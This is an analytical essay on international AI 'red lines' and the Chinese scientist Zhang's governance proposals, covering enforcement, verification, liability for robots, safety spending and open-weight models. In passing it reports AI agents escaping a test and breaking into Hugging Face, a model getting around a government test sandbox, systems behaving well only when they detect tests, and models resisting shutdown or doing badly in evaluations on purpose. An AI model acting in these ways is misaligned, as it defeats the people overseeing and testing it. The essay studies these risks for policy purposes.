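Unlike the line on power, which concerns a system's actions, the lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception concern its abilities, so a system could cross them without ever doing anything wrong.

This causes problems in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. In London the signatories wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some could carry out attacks that had once taken specialists weeks. Such a system has probably crossed the fourth Beijing line or come very close, depending on how much human direction it needs. The incident during an OpenAI test in July 2026 also tested this line, since a single incident can reveal a dangerous ability even if it causes no serious losses.

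At Oxford the signatories had wanted operators to shut down any system that crossed a red line. The London statement does not contain this demand or the term "red line". Instead, the signatories wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to the most capable models and to check the identity of other users. This is sensible, because a ban would also take the tools away from the people who repair the flaws. But it means the signatories no longer treated the cyberattack line as absolute.

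In Shanghai they had instead called for red lines on actions that AI must never take. Such lines would not restrict useful abilities, but an inspector sees a forbidden action only when it happens, either in a test or in real use, and a deceptive system may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Regulators would probably need both thresholds of ability, to decide which systems to examine closely, and red lines on conduct, to decide when to stop a system.

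### Who would enforce the lines?

The Beijing signatories wanted countries to register their most capable models and adopt rules that met a global standard. International auditors would check the rules, and any country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets.

This could work against a small country, but it is much less likely to work against the United States or China, which have the leading developers and enormous markets of their own. Each would have to let foreigners inspect a technology it regards as strategic, or trust that the other was not cheating.

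The Venice signatories proposed verification as an answer to this distrust. Independent auditors, tamper-resistant records and mechanisms built into AI chips might one day let a government confirm that a rival had declared its large training runs. The signatories pointed out that trusted verification had made earlier international agreements possible despite political tension. But they were calling for research into these methods, which nobody could yet use to police a treaty. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should work out together how to make independent checks without exposing a model's parameters or a company's trade secrets. She accepts that verification can't remove the politics, since somebody still has to decide where to set the limits.

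The legal compact proposed in London is less ambitious and could start sooner. Governments and developers would agree on when to delay a release, and no state would need to inspect another. The signatories did not say who would judge whether a model had reached a threshold, or what would happen to a company that released it anyway. The compact would also do little about open-weight models from countries outside it.

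### Governments and the 2026 deadline

In September 2025, CHAI, the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines and launched it during the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's press release. The totals later passed 300 and 90, according to its *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*.

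By early December 2026 there was no such agreement, and too little time remained to negotiate one. The campaigners had not settled on a list. They warned of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and mass unemployment is hard to prevent by limiting what any one system may do. In December 2025 The Future Society held a discussion in Athens about possible lines, on topics that went well beyond the Beijing list, including children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons and AI control of critical infrastructure. The participants did not reach full consensus on the proposals, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

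American opposition was a bigger obstacle. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the launch that this opposition would keep the Call from having much practical effect. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Chinese leaders have sounded closer to the scientists. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Venice signatories wanted similar measures, though this doesn't show that he got the ideas from them. He did not commit China to a red line in these remarks. MIRI, an American research institute, compiled its memo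 to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it is a poor source of evidence for Chinese reluctance.

Many other governments have different priorities. Before a UN dialogue on AI in summer 2026, the organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first. Countries that have little AI of their own are more immediately concerned with getting access to the technology than with limiting it.

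## Zhang's own proposals and their reach in China

On 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing meeting, Zhang spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual gathering of Chinese officials and foreign executives. He said the risk from AI models was still manageable but would rise quickly as AI moved from information into the physical and biological worlds, Yicai reported. He wanted developers to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, and he wanted scientists and entrepreneurs to "simultaneously develop and govern".

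He described three layers of risk. In software, models produce errors and false information. The danger grows when software controls robots and drones or connects to the human brain, and again when economic, financial and military systems depend on AI.

Some of the most alarming incidents since then have involved software alone. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the closed environment Britain's AI Security Institute was using to test it, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Zhang was right that the risk would grow, but he seems to have underestimated how dangerous a program could become without a physical body.

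### Five proposals

Zhang set out a fuller programme in his June 2024 paper, the one that also contains his forecasts:

1. Regulators should grade models and restrict how people use the most capable ones, with strict standards for high-risk uses such as medicine and driving.
2. AI content should carry a label, as advertisements do, and every robot should have a person or company that answers for it.
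3. Companies, state funding bodies and research institutions should put at least 10% of their investment in large models into risk research.
4. AI development should have red lines.
5. Countries should set up joint laboratories, agree on technical standards and coordinate on data privacy and security.

The grading proposal is the vaguest. Zhang wanted evaluators to measure accuracy, response speed, use of resources and protection of privacy, among other things. But speed and resource use are measures of product quality rather than safety, and he did not say which results should block a release.

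Grading by use suits a driving system because the regulator knows what the system is for. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which can help both doctors and hackers. Three months later, the Venice signatories addressed this problem by proposing thresholds based on what a model can do.

### If a robot injures someone

The joint statements dealt with registering models and have no real counterpart to Zhang's rule for robots. He treats a robot as a "subordinate" whose identity must be traceable to a legal principal, a person or an organisation such as a company.

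Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to lift residents out of bed, and the robot drops a resident, who breaks a hip. The family uses the robot's identity to trace it to the nursing home and makes a claim. The home can't argue that nobody is responsible because the robot made its own decision. The rule would help even more with a delivery robot that knocks someone down and drives off.

Now suppose the home had looked after the robot properly, and the fault lay in a software update that the manufacturer wrote using another company's AI model. The robot's identity leads to one principal, but Zhang did not say whether that should be the home, the manufacturer or the other company. He also did not say whether the principal must pay when someone else was at fault. Chinese law already lets a person injured by a defective product claim from its maker or seller, so in this case the rule may only help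 the family find out whom to claim from.

It also doesn't guarantee that the family gets any money. If the injury costs two million yuan and the registered owner is a shell company with 100,000 yuan in the bank, the family can identify the owner, but the owner can't pay the full amount. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would cover the shortfall, but the paper doesn't mention it.

Software agents are a harder case. Zhang wanted labels on digital humans and similar agents, but he explicitly proposed requiring a principal only for physical and biological ones. The rule could extend to software, but it would be as hard to apply to open-weight models as registration is. Tracing an owner also helps mainly after the harm, and an owner can't stop a system that is beyond anyone's control.

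### 10% or a third?

Zhang twice proposed 10% for safety soon after backing calls for a third. The Beijing statement came two weeks before his speech. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which he wrote with 24 others, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024, seventeen days before the date on his own paper. His co-author Gillian Hadfield said they were calling on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*.

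The two figures may be closer than they look, because they are shares of different sums. If a company spends 3 billion yuan a year on AI research and development and another 6 billion on data centres for its models, a third of its research budget is 1 billion yuan. Zhang's 10% would be 900 million if "investment in large models" includes the data centres, but 300 million if it covers only research. He did not define the term. His "risk research" is also broad, since it includes studies of regulation as well as technical work such as making models easier to interpret.

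Zhang's published work doesn't make clear why he proposed a lower figure than the third in the joint texts he signed. He wrote "10%+", so he may have meant a minimum that companies would accept now, with a third as the eventual goal. He may think a third is too much and have signed the joint texts because he agreed with the rest of them. Or he may have chosen the figure to suit an audience that would have to pay it.

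Even 10% would probably be a large increase. The *Science* paper estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, though the share of papers is a rough guide to the share of spending. In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, an investment partner at Source Code Capital, was still warning that global spending was far from adequate, according to Yicai's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

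### Two red lines or five?

In the paper, Zhang repeated the first two Beijing red lines almost word for word. The first covers self-copying and self-improvement, and the second covers seeking power. He left out the red lines on weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

He was most likely shortening the list, since he put an ellipsis after the second line. If he had been selecting the dangers of a system acting by itself, he would probably have kept deception. The omission still matters to anyone who reads only his paper, because the other lines depend on the one about deception.

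The first line is also in some tension with an earlier part of the same paper, where Zhang predicted, among other developments, agents that plan tasks, write code and achieve a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation". An agent that revises a plan after a failed attempt is harmless enough, but one that rewrites the code used to train it may cross his line, and he did not say where the boundary lies.

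### Other joint work

Zhang publicly expressed concern about extreme risks before the dialogues began. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit its signatories to any particular policy.

The Science paper went much further, urging governments to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical areas in the 2020s or 2030s. Zhang's estimate for general AI, between 2039 and 2044, barely overlaps with that period, although his definition is stricter. The paper also warned that AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers to avoid human intervention, and that unchecked progress could end in human extinction.

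"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper Zhang co-wrote, calls for well-funded expert bodies to oversee AI. At the time, the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion. The paper also proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable future systems, it recommends that governments be ready to license development and to halt it if they see worrying abilities. Zhang's own five proposals do not specify when a government should halt development.

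In 2025 Zhang sat on the planning committee for the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities with Bengio, Russell and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua. The consensus is a research agenda, which makes it easier for rival countries to support, and it sets no spending target or red lines. It sorts the open problems into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

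### What he has said since

Zhang's own warnings became more serious in 2025. He wrote that the risk of people misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm had risen from low to medium. He also said that deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human oversight were becoming more prominent in models, especially new versions. He warned that agents would be hard to predict and could set off chain reactions, and that international efforts to manage the risks were weakening. These warnings are much closer to the language of the joint statements than his 2024 speech was.

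Zhang sounded more optimistic in a June 2026 interview with the broadcaster Yang Lan. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has compared developing AI to raising a tiger. According to CNFOL, Zhang said people could make AI a lovable and obedient tiger by dealing with technical, human and systemic risks. CNFOL's article gives no reason to expect AI to be obedient, though the article is promotional and may have left out his caveats.

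Zhang doesn't seem to have commented publicly on American AI executives' calls in September 2026 to slow development. Beijing rejected the calls (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). A foreign ministry spokesman said that China gave equal weight to development and security, and that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone (Yicai). He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum.

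Others in China were blunter. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones reported and should build faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test a month earlier is evidence against his view. The scientist Gong Ke told Caixin in October that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity, though he also wanted engineers to build ethical rules into their designs.

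Zhang's call to develop and govern at the same time would fit the foreign ministry's position. But he also co-authored the Science paper, which supports halting particular systems if they become dangerous. Someone could hold both views and still oppose a general slowdown, so his silence is hard to interpret.

### Influence on policy

Zhang's proposal for labels followed existing policy. China introduced a rule in 2022 requiring conspicuous labels on synthetic content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). More detailed rules took effect in September 2025, requiring both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

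In September 2024, three months after Zhang's paper, China published an AI safety framework under the guidance of its internet regulator. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. These risks resemble his two red lines. But officials had already heard all five red lines from the scientists in Beijing that March, and the same ideas were common in Western research, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that Zhang influenced the text.

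China published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. It describes AI as already showing a "self-accelerating trend", including recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. According to MIRI, it also lists deception as a risk and discusses reports of models resisting shutdown or deliberately doing badly in tests. Zhang's paper did not cover deception. But Zhang wanted to prohibit self-improvement, while the framework calls only for "attention and vigilance".

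Under guidelines from May 2026, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions (The Straits Times). Zhang's ownership rule instead addresses who is responsible for damage an agent causes.

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Zhang was not one of its main builders. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build it: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. They mention Zhang only as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Xue, by contrast, advises China's State Council and chaired an expert body for the science ministry. The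 association mainly represents China abroad, and in mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, so even its leaders had little direct power over domestic rules.

There is better evidence that Zhang had influence as part of a group. Singer and colleagues argue that by joining international forums and signing the extinction statement, prominent Chinese figures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a lower priority than economic growth. Zhang can take some of the credit for that. At its launch, the association also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, which the dialogues had promoted. Yao and Xue, who took part in both the association and the dialogues, are a likely link.

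The scientists' concerns have not replaced the government's older ones. When the minister of state security wrote about the dangers of AI in September 2026, he put threats to social stability first and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

### Industry ties

Zhang's business connections are a reason to listen to him. He has run commercial AI projects, and his institute works with companies that would have to follow the rules he proposes. He has a better idea than most academics of whether those companies can afford to spend 10% on risk research. He can also raise the subject with executives who don't attend safety conferences.

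The same connections give him reasons to be lenient with those companies. AIR depends on them for joint projects, real data and student internships. Hai reports that its professors usually receive shares in businesses built on their research, so his colleagues gain when investors are enthusiastic about AI. Zhang told Hai that he tries to temper founders' enthusiasm by asking what problem they want to solve, what AI can do about it and who will pay. None of these questions is about danger, but the interview was mainly about investment. The Yang Lan interview came from Toutiao, the news app of ByteDance, which shares a laboratory with AIR.

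His 10% proposal could also benefit his own institute, AIR. Zhang wants industry and universities to work together on risk research, so some of the companies' money might go to institutes like his.

Zhang has called in joint statements for measures that would hurt his partners, including registration and the immediate shutdown of systems that cross a red line. The proposals he has made in his own name would burden them less. A conflict of interest could explain the difference, but so could an effort to find measures that Chinese companies might accept. AIR could remove some of the doubt by publishing how much it receives from each company and how much it spends on risk research.

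### Open-weight models

Zhang's two roles may be hardest to reconcile on open-weight models. In London he signed a declaration warning about model releases that nobody can withdraw. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and Zhang expects 80% of large models to be open-weight.

The developers argue that openness helps defenders, because security teams can inspect a model, modify it and run it themselves. Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in is a good example. It used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful (The Straits Times). Fu Ying has also defended open models against Bengio's warnings. She accepts that they may be easier to misuse but says their transparency makes problems easier to find.

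Zhang made a similar argument about Apollo in 2018, when he said that outside experts had made its public code more secure. The argument is weaker for AI models. An expert who finds a bug in driving software can send Baidu a fix, and carmakers will want to install it. Nobody can read a language model's parameters the way an expert reads code, and an attacker who has downloaded a dangerous model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

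The two positions are compatible for most models. The London signatories asked for testing, delays and filtered training data, not a ban on open weights, so a developer could meet all their requests and still publish the model. The positions would conflict over a model that was still dangerous after the delay, which a company could offer through its own monitored service but could not safely release as open weights. Zhang does not seem to have said whether he would want a Chinese company to keep such a model closed.
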